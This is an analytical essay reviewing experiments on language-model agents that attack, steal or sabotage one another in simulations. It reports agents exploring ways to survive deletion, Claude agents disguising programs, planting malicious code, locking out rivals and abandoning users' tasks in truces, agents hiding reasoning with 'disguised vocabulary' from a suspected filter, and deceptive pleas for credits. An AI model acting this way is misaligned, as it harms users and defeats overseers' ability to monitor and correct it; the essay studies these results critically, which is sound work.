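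These agents did not evolve by selection. They can reproduce, but every offspring runs on the same model with the same weights, so a lineage that often attacks does not pass on a stronger tendency to attack. Rewards do not change the model during the simulation either.

### The rules of the grid and the wording of the prompt

Masumori and Ikegami modelled their world on Sugarscape, Epstein and Axtell's older simulation of simple rule-following agents competing for resources. Their world is a grid of 30 by 30 cells, some of which contain an energy source worth 50 units. An agent uses 2 units of energy to move, 1 to stay put and 150 to reproduce, and it dies if it runs out. Agents see only the cells around them, exchange short messages with neighbours, and keep notes from their last three steps. An agent can also give energy to a neighbour, or kill a neighbour and take its energy, so killing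 here is both predation and cannibalism.

Masumori and Ikegami describe their instructions as minimal. The prompt in their appendix contains no survival goal, but it lists the option to "attack and kill other agents in your local view to get their energy". It also includes a warning that an agent whose energy drops below zero will die, and a request for the agent's "thoughts and feelings" at every step. The answer form has a line for an attack next to the lines for sharing and messages. The model therefore decided only whether to kill, while the researchers supplied the ability, the reason and a reminder at every step.

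Agents also give up little by attacking. The prompt doesn't list attacking as using energy, and an agent can attack and move in the same step because the attack has its own line on the form. By contrast, an attack used up the whole step in the simulation by Bejjani and colleagues.

In preliminary experiments, Masumori and Ikegami replaced "attack and kill" with "attack and eliminate" or just "attack", and the agents behaved much the same. So the word "kill" probably doesn't explain the attacks. A more informative test would be to omit "to get their energy" and see whether the agents discover that benefit themselves.

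### Two agents and no food

The most striking results come from a trial with two agents in adjacent cells. Each starts with 20 units of energy, and there are no energy sources anywhere on the grid. If both stay still, each lasts about 20 steps. Suppose that a kill costs nothing and transfers all the victim's energy. An agent that kills at step $t$ has $20-t$ units of its own and gains as many again, so its total life is

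$$t + 2(20-t) = 40 - t$$

steps. Killing at once nearly doubles the killer's life, and every step of waiting shortens it by one. But the killer starves too, since there is nothing else to eat. The pair has about 40 steps of life between them, however they divide it.

Killing is worthwhile only if the killer finds food in the extra time. The agents had reason to expect food, because they were told in their system prompt that there are energy sources on the grid. Masumori and Ikegami write that they used the same prompt in all experiments, so the statement was false in this trial.

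They ran the trial with eight models made by OpenAI (GPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). In a second condition, they added one sentence to the prompt: "You are a player in a simulation game." They don't report the number of trials, but every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, and the standard deviations for sharing fit six trials per condition. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials (83.3%) under the original prompt and in one of six (16.7%) under the game prompt.

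| Model | Trials with an attack, default | Trials with an attack, "game" | Trials with sharing, default | Trials with sharing, "game" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 0 | 0 |
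| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 3 of 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With so few trials, even the large differences are uncertain. If the extra sentence had no effect on GPT-4o, its six attacks in twelve trials would still split at least as unevenly as five to one about 8% of the time. Testing eight models also makes it more likely that at least one shows such a gap by chance. The finding that the Claude models never attacked in 24 trials is more reliable, but it is compatible (at the usual 95% level) with a true attack rate of up to about 12%.

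The study also can't show how much scarcity contributed to the attacks, because Masumori and Ikegami report no matching two-agent trial with food nearby. Leibo and colleagues, by contrast, trained agents with different food supplies in Gathering. Masumori and Ikegami's larger experiment had up to 60 agents and food to gather, but it differs in too many other ways to serve as a control. GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash agents attacked there too, at least occasionally. Agents in that experiment could reproduce only while fewer than 60 were alive, so a kill in a full world made room for a birth as well as yielding energy. Polyworld had a similar limit, and it is unknown whether the limit encouraged killing in either simulation.

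### A survival instinct or a survival story

Masumori and Ikegami conclude that some of the models have "genuine survival instincts". Part of their argument is that GPT-4o attacked less when the prompt described the situation as a game. They suggest that its attacks under the default prompt therefore came from a real concern for survival and not from game tactics.

That would be more convincing if the default prompt, a list of permitted moves, prices and coordinates, were less like a game. The other models don't follow the pattern consistently either. Gemini-2.5-Pro attacked equally often under both prompts. Gemini-2.5-Flash stopped attacking under the game prompt, according to the results table, although the paper's text mistakenly reverses this.

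Imitation explains the drop at least as well, because adding the word "game" changes the kind of text the model is continuing. Some of the agents' messages read like lines from a survival story in which a desperate character kills and regrets it. One agent wrote, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." Another, which said it had been attacked first, ended its message with "No hard feelings." Both gave energy as their reason and neither expressed anger, which counts against hostility. But the messages don't show whether the agents attacked to get energy or were imitating a character who would, and nobody tested whether the written reasons caused the attacks.

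A model with a stable drive to survive should also protect itself when there is nobody to attack. In a second experiment, Masumori and Ikegami instructed agents to fetch a treasure within 20 steps, and in one version the only route crossed poison that the prompt described as deadly. GPT-4o, the most frequent attacker, complied in a third of trials, which is consistent with a survival drive. But Gemini-2.5-Pro, which had killed in half its trials, walked into the poison every time. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which never attacked and usually gave energy away, complied as rarely as GPT-4o.

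Refusing to enter the poison isn't clear evidence of self-preservation. The models that always complied advanced fewer than seven cells on average, about half as far as on the safe route, presumably because the poison killed them. An agent might therefore refuse because it has to survive to collect the treasure. GPT-4o-mini complied only half the time even when the route was safe, so some failures had nothing to do with danger.

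The paper's claim that larger models are more aggressive is even weaker. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, each the larger model of its pair in the table, never attacked. Gemini-2.5-Flash attacked as often as the larger Gemini-2.5-Pro under the default prompt.

Masumori and Ikegami trace the behaviour to human writing, which is full of reasoning about survival. Their explanation is close to imitation, though they leave open whether the models have formed goals or are matching patterns. If an agent kills because killing fits the story, it has still killed, but changing the story should change its behaviour.

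### Simulations that separate need from instruction

*Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) introduces DECIDE-SIM, a simulation in which the agents can always keep everyone alive, unlike in the two-agent trial, where no choice could keep both agents alive for long. Agents can draw between 0.5 and 5 units of power per turn from a shared battery, give power to one another, or take 10 units from a forbidden grid that supplies humans. Even in the poorest setting, everyone survives if each agent draws 2.5 units from the battery. No agent there has to tap the grid, though one might do so for fear that others will take more than their share.

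The instructions in DECIDE-SIM explicitly describe using the grid as "a major ethical violation". This makes restraint harder to interpret, because an agent that leaves the grid alone may be responding to the label rather than the harm. One could test this by describing the same consequences for the humans without calling use of the grid a violation.

*Survival Games* (2025) varies the agent's goal. A robot controlled by a language model shares scarce food with two simulated humans, who follow fixed rules, for about six simulated days. One prompt encourages the robot to keep everyone alive, while another emphasises its own survival, even at others' expense. A robot that steals under the second prompt is largely following instructions, but theft under the first would need another explanation. Masumori and Ikegami's grid prompt is somewhere between the two because it states no goal and leaves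 the model to infer one from a warning about death.

Giving language-model players personas, or descriptions of character, can also change who survives. In *ALYMPICS* (2023), personas raised the players' survival rate when supplies were low but reduced it when supplies were moderate, and some individual players did much better or worse with a persona than without. Players that began with few resources competed more aggressively than those that began with plenty.

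### Emergence World's tools and roles

The startup Emergence AI ran five copies of Emergence World, a simulated town with more than 40 locations, for 15 days (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026, *Emergence World*). Each town had ten agents, and every agent had a role. In four towns, a single model controlled all the agents: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini or xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast. The fifth town used a mixture of all four models. The agents acted through more than 120 tools, which are commands for actions such as walking to the library, sending a message or voting at the town hall.

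In this simulation, an agent's energy constantly declines, and the prompt contains the warning "YOU WILL DIE if it reaches 0%". The first item in the prompt's "ultimate goal" is "to live". To recharge, the agent has to go home and spend credits. It starts with three and can earn more by presenting its achievements to the other agents, who vote on who deserves a grant.

Three tools let agents punch each other, steal credits and set buildings on fire. Their descriptions call these acts illegal or criminal, but the instructions also give agents reasons to commit them:

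- Theft takes all of the victim's credits, up to ten. The thief can spend them on energy, so theft is predation by the definition used here.
- Punching is on a list of ways to restore "Influence", one of the agent's four needs. The next sentence calls physical violence criminal. Hugging and kissing are on the same list, so an agent that only wanted Influence could get it legally.
- Arson closes a building for four hours and brings the arsonist no credits or energy. Its description reserves it for when "your character is driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos".

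Arson looks the most like hostility because it harms others without material gain for the agent. But imitation is a strong alternative explanation, because the tool's description presents the agent as a character and supplies the motives. Akkil and colleagues could test this by describing the tool only as one that closes a building for four hours.

The agents' roles also encourage conflict. One agent, Anchor, has the title of conflict mediator, but its instructions are to "manufacture productive conflict", including through physical confrontations, and they say that "Complacency is the enemy". In the Grok world, another agent punched Anchor on the first day, and Anchor punched back with the words "punch the complacency out!" Flora, the resource strategist, was instructed to promote taxes and penalties that punish inaction. About an hour later, it threatened "tax evaders" and then stole Anchor's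 credits.

The Claude agents had the same role texts. On the first day in their world, Flora proposed an "Inaction Tax" to redistribute credits from stagnant agents, and the others voted it through. The role can explain why both Floras were preoccupied with idle wealth, but not why one proposed a tax while the other stole from someone. This difference in behavior is better evidence of a difference between the models than the crime totals alone.

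### What happened in the five towns

Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*, the company's announcement of the experiment, gives these totals for one run of each town.

| Town | Recorded "crimes" | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 (within about 4 days) |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 (within 7 days) |

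The ten Gemini agents committed 683 crimes in total over the whole run, or about 4.6 per agent per day. Dividing the Grok total by ten agents and four days gives almost the same rate, but the true rate among living Grok agents was higher because some died before the end. As a share of all actions, Gemini's crime rate was slightly higher, at 5.3% against Grok's 4.6%. All the Gemini agents survived and all the Grok agents died, so the amount of crime can't by itself explain the collapse of the Grok town.

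Fewer than 5% of the Grok agents' actions were punches, thefts or arsons, although SAN's *Researchers put chatbots in a simulation* reports that they spent all their time hurting each other instead of earning energy. Agents in this town die only when their energy runs out or the others vote to remove them, so the Grok agents could not have beaten one another to death. Theft could have contributed to the deaths, since a victim without credits cannot recharge. Avaz's *Užasavajuća simulacija otkrila pravu istinu* counts 71 thefts by the Grok agents, along with 106 assaults and 6 arsons. The GPT-5-mini agents committed almost no crimes and died because they failed to do what was needed to survive. Akkil and colleagues could find out how much the attacks mattered by rerunning the Grok town without the theft tool and seeing how long its agents last.

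### How reliable the crime counts are

A "crime" in this experiment is a punch, theft or arson that succeeded. Failed attempts, threats and lies don't count. Gizmodo noted when the results first came out that the experiment didn't seem to define the word, and the paper by Akkil and colleagues later defined it.

Even with a definition, the totals vary. The company's announcement gives 352 crimes for the mixed town, but the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237. One part of the paper lists 28 arsons by Flora in that town, and another lists 56. Akkil and colleagues don't explain either discrepancy, so the figures are reliable enough to distinguish a total of 683 from a total of 2, but not to compare similar totals. An automatic classifier found 600 violations in the same town, but it also counted failed attempts, suspected lies and mentions of past acts, so the paper doesn't use it to count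 crimes.

Leaving out lies also makes the Claude town look better. Akkil and colleagues checked suspected deception against the town's records and confirmed more of it there than in any other town. In 18 messages, Claude agents asked others for credits and claimed to have none when the ledger showed that they had some. Several of these messages were the same plea sent to different agents. An agent that gives away a credit in response to a false plea loses it just as if it had been stolen, though a thief can take ten at once.

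Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and report that the overall outcomes were consistent, although the numbers varied. They publish figures from only one representative run per town. The hundreds of crimes within a run aren't independent observations, because one punch often provokes another. Each town therefore counts as roughly one observation in a comparison of models, and the unpublished repeats are the main reason to think the differences between models aren't due to chance. In their limitations section, they warn against drawing causal conclusions about the models, but elsewhere they attribute high crime counts to the model rather than the environment.

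The choice of models also limits the results. Akkil and colleagues used cheaper versions because ten agents running for 15 days make many calls, and they caution that the companies' best models might behave differently. The versions may also be poorly matched, because GPT-5-mini is a reduced version of a larger model, whereas Claude Sonnet is not Anthropic's smallest line. Some of the difference between those two towns could therefore reflect ability, especially since the GPT-5-mini agents starved.

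Emergence AI also has a commercial interest in the outcome. Fortune (2026) describes it as an enterprise AI startup, and the company's announcement argues that future AI systems need "formally verified safety architectures", meaning safeguards that can be mathematically proved correct. Its chief executive, Satya Nitta, discussed the same remedy with Verdict. A simulated town full of rule-breaking agents helps promote that position. This interest does not make the results wrong, and others can check the crime counts because the company has released its prompts and logs.

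Some accounts claimed more than the company did. Nitta cautioned, according to Avaz, that the results do not directly forecast the real world. But *Grok AI Causes Total Societal Collapse in Simulation* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, classifies the end of the Grok town as harm to communities, "even if virtual". Its AI-generated summary also states that Gemini "maintained order", although the Gemini town had the most recorded crimes.

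According to Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, the researchers think the models were inclined to commit crimes because they had ample time to "evolve" distinct personalities. Agents do accumulate memories and grudges over two weeks, and crime in the Gemini town continued to the end. But no agent was born in any of the five towns, so nothing evolved in the biological sense. Time also does not explain the fighting in the Grok town well, because it started within hours.

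### Provocation in the mixed town

The mixed town drew attention because Claude agents broke rules there but not in their own town. Emergence AI concludes that a safe agent can "learn" unsafe norms from its peers. The evidence is three acts by one agent, Kade. Flora, controlled by Gemini in this town, had burned down Kade's home twice and the shared library twice. On the tenth day, Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice.

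Kade committed no violations in the Claude town, but it also took fewer actions there, 1,826 compared with 4,122 in the mixed town. At its mixed-town rate, the expected number of violations in the Claude town was 1.3, with about a one-in-four chance of none. More importantly, nobody burned its home in the Claude town. Retaliation against the agent that had attacked it explains the episode without any change in norms. Lovely, the other Claude agent in the mixed town, had the same neighbours and committed no violations.

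A better test would record whether Claude agents in a violent town attack neighbours who have done them no harm. Such attacks would be likely if the agents had absorbed a norm of violence, but not if they were only retaliating against agents that had attacked them.

The Grok agents changed in the opposite direction, with violations falling from 4.6% of their actions in their own town to 0.4% in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues attribute the drop to the influence of better-behaved neighbours, but it may also have other causes. The Grok agents filled only three of the ten roles in the mixed town, so the two percentages come from different sets of roles. They also had fewer neighbours likely to retaliate, and chains of retaliation had produced much of the violence in the Grok town.

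Akkil and colleagues argue that violations depend on the model and not on the role, and the extremes support them. Kade's role produced violations in 3.6% of actions when Grok played it in the Grok town, and in 0.07% when Claude played it in the mixed town. But two of the three Gemini agents in the mixed town, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 violations in the paper's breakdown. The third, Anchor, committed only three, although its instructions recommend physical confrontation. Since all three agents ran on the same model, something else made a large difference. SAN reports that Flora and Mira had labelled each other romantic partners and reinforced each other's behaviour. This plausibly contributed, but confirming it would require pairing the same two roles without the relationship.

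### Newer models and staged crises

According to HuffPost's *Πείραμα με AI agents* (2026), Emergence AI started a second experiment, Emergence World 2, on 29 June 2026. It ran for 16 days in seven towns, each with a single model. The models included newer ones, such as GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. This time the researchers also staged crises, including phishing attacks and misinformation campaigns.

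*AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) reports that agents in one town accepted false information from others without checking it and voted to "kill" another agent. Removing an agent is an attack by the definition used here, but it differs from punching and stealing because the town's rules in the first experiment allowed agents to remove one another by vote. If the voters believed the false information, they were voting to deal with an apparent problem, and their fault was failing to check the information. Giving the same agents accurate information before a vote would show whether the false claims decided the outcome.

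The researchers also planted a false claim that human lawmakers were preparing to shut down the agents' world. Agents that believed a shutdown was possible explored ways of surviving deletion. The first Emergence World prompt had told its agents that their ultimate goal was to live. If the second prompt kept that line, the agents were pursuing an assigned goal, and their behavior would not confirm the survival instinct that Masumori and Ikegami proposed. Repeating the false claim without that line would be a fairer test of whether the models seek to survive without being told to.

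*Нова притеснителна симулация* reports that, as in the first experiment, the town populated only by Grok agents ended on the fourth day, when the agents ran out of energy after failing to cooperate. Barkley doesn't give counts of punches, thefts or arsons for each model, so it isn't clear whether the newer models attacked one another less than their predecessors.

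## Claude agents that sabotaged one another over incompatible tasks

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a conflict among three copies of one Claude model that were doing ordinary software work. Their instructions were incompatible, and they began to shut down one another's programs and lock one another out of the computer they shared. The agents in Emergence World had energy that ran out and a tool for punching, and some had roles that included advice to use it, but the Claude agents had none of these.

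### Three agents and one program

Each of the three agents worked in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, on its own virtual machine (a simulated computer). A fourth virtual machine held a backend, the server-side part of an application, written in Python. Anthropic told each agent to migrate this backend to a different language (Rust, Go or TypeScript) without mentioning the other agents. Each model had 120 runs of up to four hours each.

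The backend could end up in only one language, so at most one agent could succeed. The agents also had administrator rights on the shared machine, so they could close accounts as well as install software. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), an essay on a personal blog, points out that the researchers had granted those rights, assigned the contradictory tasks and provided no channel for communication. The researchers therefore created the conflict and made attacks possible, but left the agents to decide whether to attack, negotiate or ask a human.

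Anthropic says behaviour it had seen in real use inspired the experiment's design, but it doesn't describe that behaviour. It published the experiment as a blog post, with no paper or code, so outsiders can't check how strongly Anthropic prompted each agent to finish its task.

### From interference to sabotage

When an agent deploys its own version of the backend, it replaces whatever was running before. At first this harm is unintentional, because the agents don't know they have rivals. But the agent whose version was replaced sees only that its work has stopped running, with no message to explain why.

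According to Anthropic, every model it tested quickly assumed that the other agents were impeding it on purpose. The agents then protected their own work and sabotaged their rivals'. They disabled accounts, repeatedly shut down competing programs, and planted malicious code that looked like another agent's. The sabotage grew more aggressive as the runs went on, and included programs that copied themselves.

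Each agent's self-defence gave the others more evidence of an enemy. An agent that had at first only lost its place on the server might now find that another agent had deliberately closed its account. The suspicion began as a mistake but became partly correct, because the agents were now obstructing one another on purpose, though they did it to finish their tasks.

The escalation may have been worse because all three agents were copies of the same model. In other experiments in the same post, copies of one model tended to make the same choices. When 30 agents started work together, 18 gave a branch of their code the same name, and in a repeated prisoner's dilemma all the players defected at the same moment. If one copy retaliates against interference, the other two probably will too. Anthropic doesn't make this connection, and confirming it would require runs with a mixture of models.

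Closing a rival's account is an attack that removes a competitor rather than predation, like a hit from the beam in Gathering. In another experiment in the post, the harm could have been a by-product throughout, because an agent could ruin a shared queue for the others without knowing they existed. The agents had no way to coordinate and had to share a system of limited capacity, which they flooded with automatic requests, up to 30 per second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

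### Force, passivity and truce

Anthropic sorted the runs into four outcomes. A run ended by force if an agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one refused to continue, and by truce if all agreed on a resolution. The remaining runs were still unsettled when time ran out.

Mythos 5, the most capable model Anthropic had trained as of its release in June 2026, ended 98% of its runs (about 118 of 120) in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Most runs with Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 settled within two hours.

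Hyrax's *When Agents Fight* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells code verification, reports that 61% of Sonnet 4.6 runs and 60% of Opus 4.6 runs ended by force. These figures were probably read off Anthropic's chart. The post also makes at least one clear error, attributing a UK AI Security Institute figure to Anthropic, so its numbers are best treated as approximate. With 120 runs per model, the gap between these models and Mythos 5 is unlikely to be due to chance. But all 120 runs repeat one scenario, so the gap might be smaller or larger in a different dispute.

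The 98% also includes runs that Anthropic counts as truces even though the agents fought first. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent locked the others out, then reversed the lockout and agreed to a truce. Anthropic says these models "often" lock out their rivals first, but doesn't say how often.

Anthropic explains that models better at carrying out plans can also take forceful action more quickly. A lockout is a short technical job for such a model, while finding out what its rivals want takes longer, which may be why the attack came first. An agent can also change course without bargaining with a rival. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) tested models one at a time in simulated workplaces and found that a model sometimes attempted a harmful action early in a run, then reversed course and refused.

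Anthropic concludes that getting along with other agents is a separate ability from others, and that stronger models don't necessarily coordinate better. The outcomes only partly support this. Mythos 5 was the strongest model and almost always reached a truce, so greater capability may well have helped to end conflicts. But it didn't prevent conflicts from starting, and it made the lockouts more effective. As with the larger networks in Gathering and Wolfpack, greater capability could help with both fighting and cooperating. The Claude models also differ in their training, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of capability.

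Anthropic attributes the weaker record of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 to a recurring failure to consider the goals of others, which kept these models escalating in the name of their instructions. It suspects that good coordination also requires the judgement to stop and defer to a human when a situation is ambiguous. In another Anthropic experiment, up to 80 agents built a computer game together. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided the clashes that the older models had, but mainly by leaving one another's files alone. Three agents working on a single backend could not avoid one another this way.

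In several runs with Mythos 5, the agents settled the matter by a tournament, comparing the performance of the versions in each language and keeping the fastest. In Anthropic's example, the Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but would probably favour Rust, and described its proposal as "self-serving but genuinely principled". The other two conceded gracefully and abandoned the migrations their users had asked for. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* objects that two of the three users lost what they had requested in a deal they knew nothing about. A truce in these results therefore shows that the agents stopped fighting, but not whether they completed their users' tasks.

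### Agents that mistook conflicting instructions for hostility

In the migration experiment, the agents wrongly saw malice in one another, as journalists had in the Gathering agents. Anthropic reports that some of them communicated their goals, recognised that their rivals had conflicting instructions and were not hostile, and then stopped escalating. In many of these runs, they left written apologies for their malicious behaviour, cleaned up their malicious code, explained the conflict and asked a human to intervene.

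This suggests that the misreading kept the fights going, but the agents that corrected it were also exchanging messages, which they could have used to propose compromises as well as to clear up the misunderstanding. Telling the agents at the start that two colleagues had different instructions would separate the two effects. Any sabotage that remained would come from the incompatible goals.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 and its sister model Fable 5 describes agents that were supposed to solve maths problems independently. A faulty set-up sometimes started several of them in the same directory, where they shared files and a limit on how often they could call outside services. Many of these agents killed the others' processes and tried to protect their own with disguises and decoys. Some wrongly concluded that a safety filter was stopping them because of certain words in their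 reasoning. An agent that blames a filter need not believe it has a hostile rival, so competition for shared resources may be enough to start such a fight.

Nobody designed that conflict, which partly answers the objection that Anthropic staged the later one. But the earlier conflict is the only incident of its kind that Anthropic found when it monitored internal use of Mythos 5, so it is poor evidence that such fights are common.

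The agents' suspicion doesn't seem to come from a general tendency to see malice. In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) asked models to rate the motives of a doctor who learns of a colleague's fraudulent billing. When the doctor reported it, four recent Claude models attributed less intent to harm the colleague than human readers did. In a similar story about an insurance employee, Google's Gemma 4 12B could name any motive, and it mentioned a wish to harm or embarrass the colleagues in at most 1% of its answers, compared with 8.5% to 16.3% of human answers. When the story included a sentence giving the employee a grudge, the model mentioned such a wish in 55% to 93% of its answers.

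Reading about a whistleblower is very different from losing one's own work, and the Claude models in that study are newer than those in the migration experiment. Still, the effect of the added sentence points to an explanation. A model that rarely brings up malice unprompted may do so readily once the situation suggests a reason, and a program that keeps disappearing could be one.

Models may also blame the wrong party for a failure. *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment* (2026) asked models to explain ambiguous failures from the point of view of either the agent that had acted or an observer. All the models showed some tendency to blame circumstances when they took the actor's view and the agent when they took the observer's. GPT-5.1 rarely did this (5%), but it had a second bias: from either point of view, it blamed the agent rather than the human user in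 94% of cases. If the Claude models share that second bias, it would have misled them here, because human instructions caused the first clashes.

Claude agents colluded when their interests coincided. In a pricing game in the same post, Anthropic told each seller to maximise its own profit and gave the sellers a private channel. By the third round, they had agreed on minimum prices. Without the channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny through a public list. This behaviour is hard to reconcile with a general hostility towards other agents.

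### What the written reasoning shows

Anthropic published excerpts of the reasoning that Claude models wrote before acting, which show that at least some of the sabotage was deliberate rather than a by-product. Opus 4.6 planned to disguise its program as a rival's so that the rival's monitoring would leave it alone. Opus 4.8 planned to give an innocuous name to a program meant to shut down others.

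The agents' reasons in the excerpts concern the task. Mythos Preview considered removing two rivals' access, which it called "Very aggressive, potentially harmful to real colleagues". It then weighed that harm against an endless contest that would make the server unusable. The excerpt ends before a decision, but Mythos Preview treated harm to the colleagues as a reason not to remove their access, which an agent seeking harm for its own sake would not do.

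After a truce, many of the agents removed their malicious code, which also counts against hostility. If they had attacked only as a means to an end, this makes sense where they had reached an agreement and had nothing more to gain from sabotage. It is harder to explain why a Mythos agent that had already locked out its rivals would let them back in. The reason may be training that discourages harm to others, or it may be imitation. Opus 4.8 wrote, "I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon" (a daemon is a program that runs in the background), which sounds like a programmer's apology after an argument at work, and models are trained on plenty of those. The prompt apparently didn't assign the agents characters, unlike the one in Emergence World, so the case for imitation is weaker here, though nobody has tested it.

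Anthropic selected only a handful of excerpts from hundreds of runs, so the rest could contain expressions of spite. The reason an agent writes down also may not be what caused its act. In the accidental fight over the maths problems, agents that thought a filter was reading their reasoning decided to defend themselves by using what they called a "disguised vocabulary" in it. Anthropic also found cases in which Mythos 5 was polite to a user while measurements of its internal activity indicated that it had registered the user as abusive. The courteous notes that accompanied a truce could differ from the model's internal state in the same way, but Anthropic doesn't report such measurements for the migration runs.

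The runs that ended in passivity might provide better evidence than the notes. Once two agents have given up, the third has little to gain by attacking them. If it stopped, it may have attacked only to finish its task. If it kept disabling their accounts, it might have been hostile, or it might still have expected them to return. Anthropic presumably has the records needed to check.

### Outside commentary

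Security specialists quoted in TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war* mostly avoided attributing malice to the agents. Jeremiah Fowler of Black Hills Information Security said that two agents could cause an incident "simply because neither understands the intent or authority of the other". Seemant Sehgal, who runs the security company BreachLock, said conflict is foreseeable when autonomous systems have competing objectives and the means to act on them.

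TechRadar described the experiment as "a battle for the survival of the fittest", which is misleading because nothing evolved. A win for the Rust agent did not make the next run's agents more likely to attack. The word "paranoid" in the headline fits the agents' first reaction better than their later ones, because their rivals really were sabotaging them by then.

*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* warns against using the 98% figure to predict what happens in real workplaces, where contradictory tasks and unrestricted access seldom occur together. The experiment can show how such a conflict develops, but not how often one will arise. The essay also stresses that a single company tested only its own models. Anthropic expects agents in real use to behave less uniformly, because they will have different backgrounds and won't all be Claude.

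No independent team appears to have repeated the experiment. The closest study is *The Troy Moment* (2026), which gave agents programming tasks containing a real bug and a protected test that no correct repair could pass. Agents working in groups typically checked a peer's claim before acting on it. The agents in Anthropic's experiment had no such claim to check at first, because the first sign of a rival was the damage to their work.

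## How to tell an intended attack from an artefact

The Claude agents in Anthropic's migration experiment mistook interference for malice on little evidence, and people do the same with much simpler things. For *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed students a short film of two triangles and a disc moving around a box with a door. Nearly all the students told a story about living characters, and many described the large triangle as a bully.

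In *Vehicles* (1984), the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg started from the mechanism instead. One of his imaginary machines has two light sensors, each driving the wheel on the opposite side. A lamp to the left excites the left sensor more, so the right wheel turns faster. The vehicle turns towards the lamp, speeds up as the light gets stronger and rams it. Braitenberg called this vehicle aggressive. The same vehicle with each sensor connected to the wheel on its own side turns away from the lamp, and he called that one a coward.

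Labels can have the same effect before anyone has watched the agents. A simulator's log could record the same event as "homicide" or as "transfer of 20 energy units". Emergence AI's "crimes" is a label of this kind, because the count includes acts regardless of what led to them.

### A warning from ape language research

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on "scheming" by AI systems, the covert pursuit of goals their developers did not want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers relied on striking anecdotes, such as the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Herbert Terrace then recorded every exchange between his chimpanzee Nim and the trainers, and found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see. Nim's famous 16-sign "sentence" was a string of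 demands for an orange, which fits the duller explanation that signing frantically brought treats.

A prompt can cue the behaviour being tested, much as Nim's trainers cued the chimpanzee's signs. Masumori and Ikegami's prompt, for instance, suggested both killing and a reason for it. Summerfield and colleagues raise the same objection to an Anthropic experiment in which a model blackmailed an employee, because the scenario put the model under strong pressure and closed off other ways of reaching its goal. Such an experiment shows that a model can produce the behaviour, but gives little evidence of how often it would do so elsewhere.

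They also argue that perfect behaviour is the wrong baseline. One study of models that cheated at chess included unexpected moves in its definition of a "hack", so a plain blunder could count as cheating. An attack rate can likewise count mistakes as attacks. If an agent picks pointless commands in 5% of its turns, those mistakes are enough to explain an attack rate of 5%.

Summerfield and colleagues object to using words for mental states when an experiment hasn't ruled out a simpler explanation. They accept that such words are sometimes reasonable, and they don't dismiss the risk of scheming.

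### Goals as predictions

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's view offers a reply to this caution. He holds that we may ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour (MacDermott, Fox et al., 2024, *Measuring Goal-Directedness*). On this view, we can fairly say that the vehicle is trying to reach the lamp, because this helps us predict where it will go if somebody moves the lamp. We have no reason to add that it hates the lamp, because that would not help us predict anything further.

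MacDermott and colleagues turn Dennett's idea into a number. They take a candidate goal $U$ and build models of an agent that pursues it with more or less skill but otherwise acts at random. They then ask how much better the best of these models predicts the agent's choices than blind guessing does. For a single choice $D$ among $n$ options in situation $s$, the score is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log \pi'(D\mid s)-\log\tfrac{1}{n}\right]$$

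where $\pi$ is the agent's actual behaviour and $\pi'$ ranges over the models. Their example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores $-0.50-(-0.69)=0.19$. One that always goes towards it scores 0.69, and one that ignores it scores 0.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable. MacDermott and colleagues note that a minus sign could mark such cases. A measure of hostility would need that sign. Without it, an agent that always spares its neighbours would score as high on "harming neighbours" as one that always kills them.

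The measure also can't separate goals that go together in the world where the agent is observed. MacDermott and colleagues prove that multiplying a goal's values by a constant, or adding a constant to them, leaves the score unchanged. Suppose an agent's only source of energy is killing, and every kill yields 30 units. "Get energy" and "cause deaths" are then the same goal on two scales, so they get the same score. Observing the agent can't distinguish them unless someone changes the world so that it can get energy without killing or kill without getting energy.

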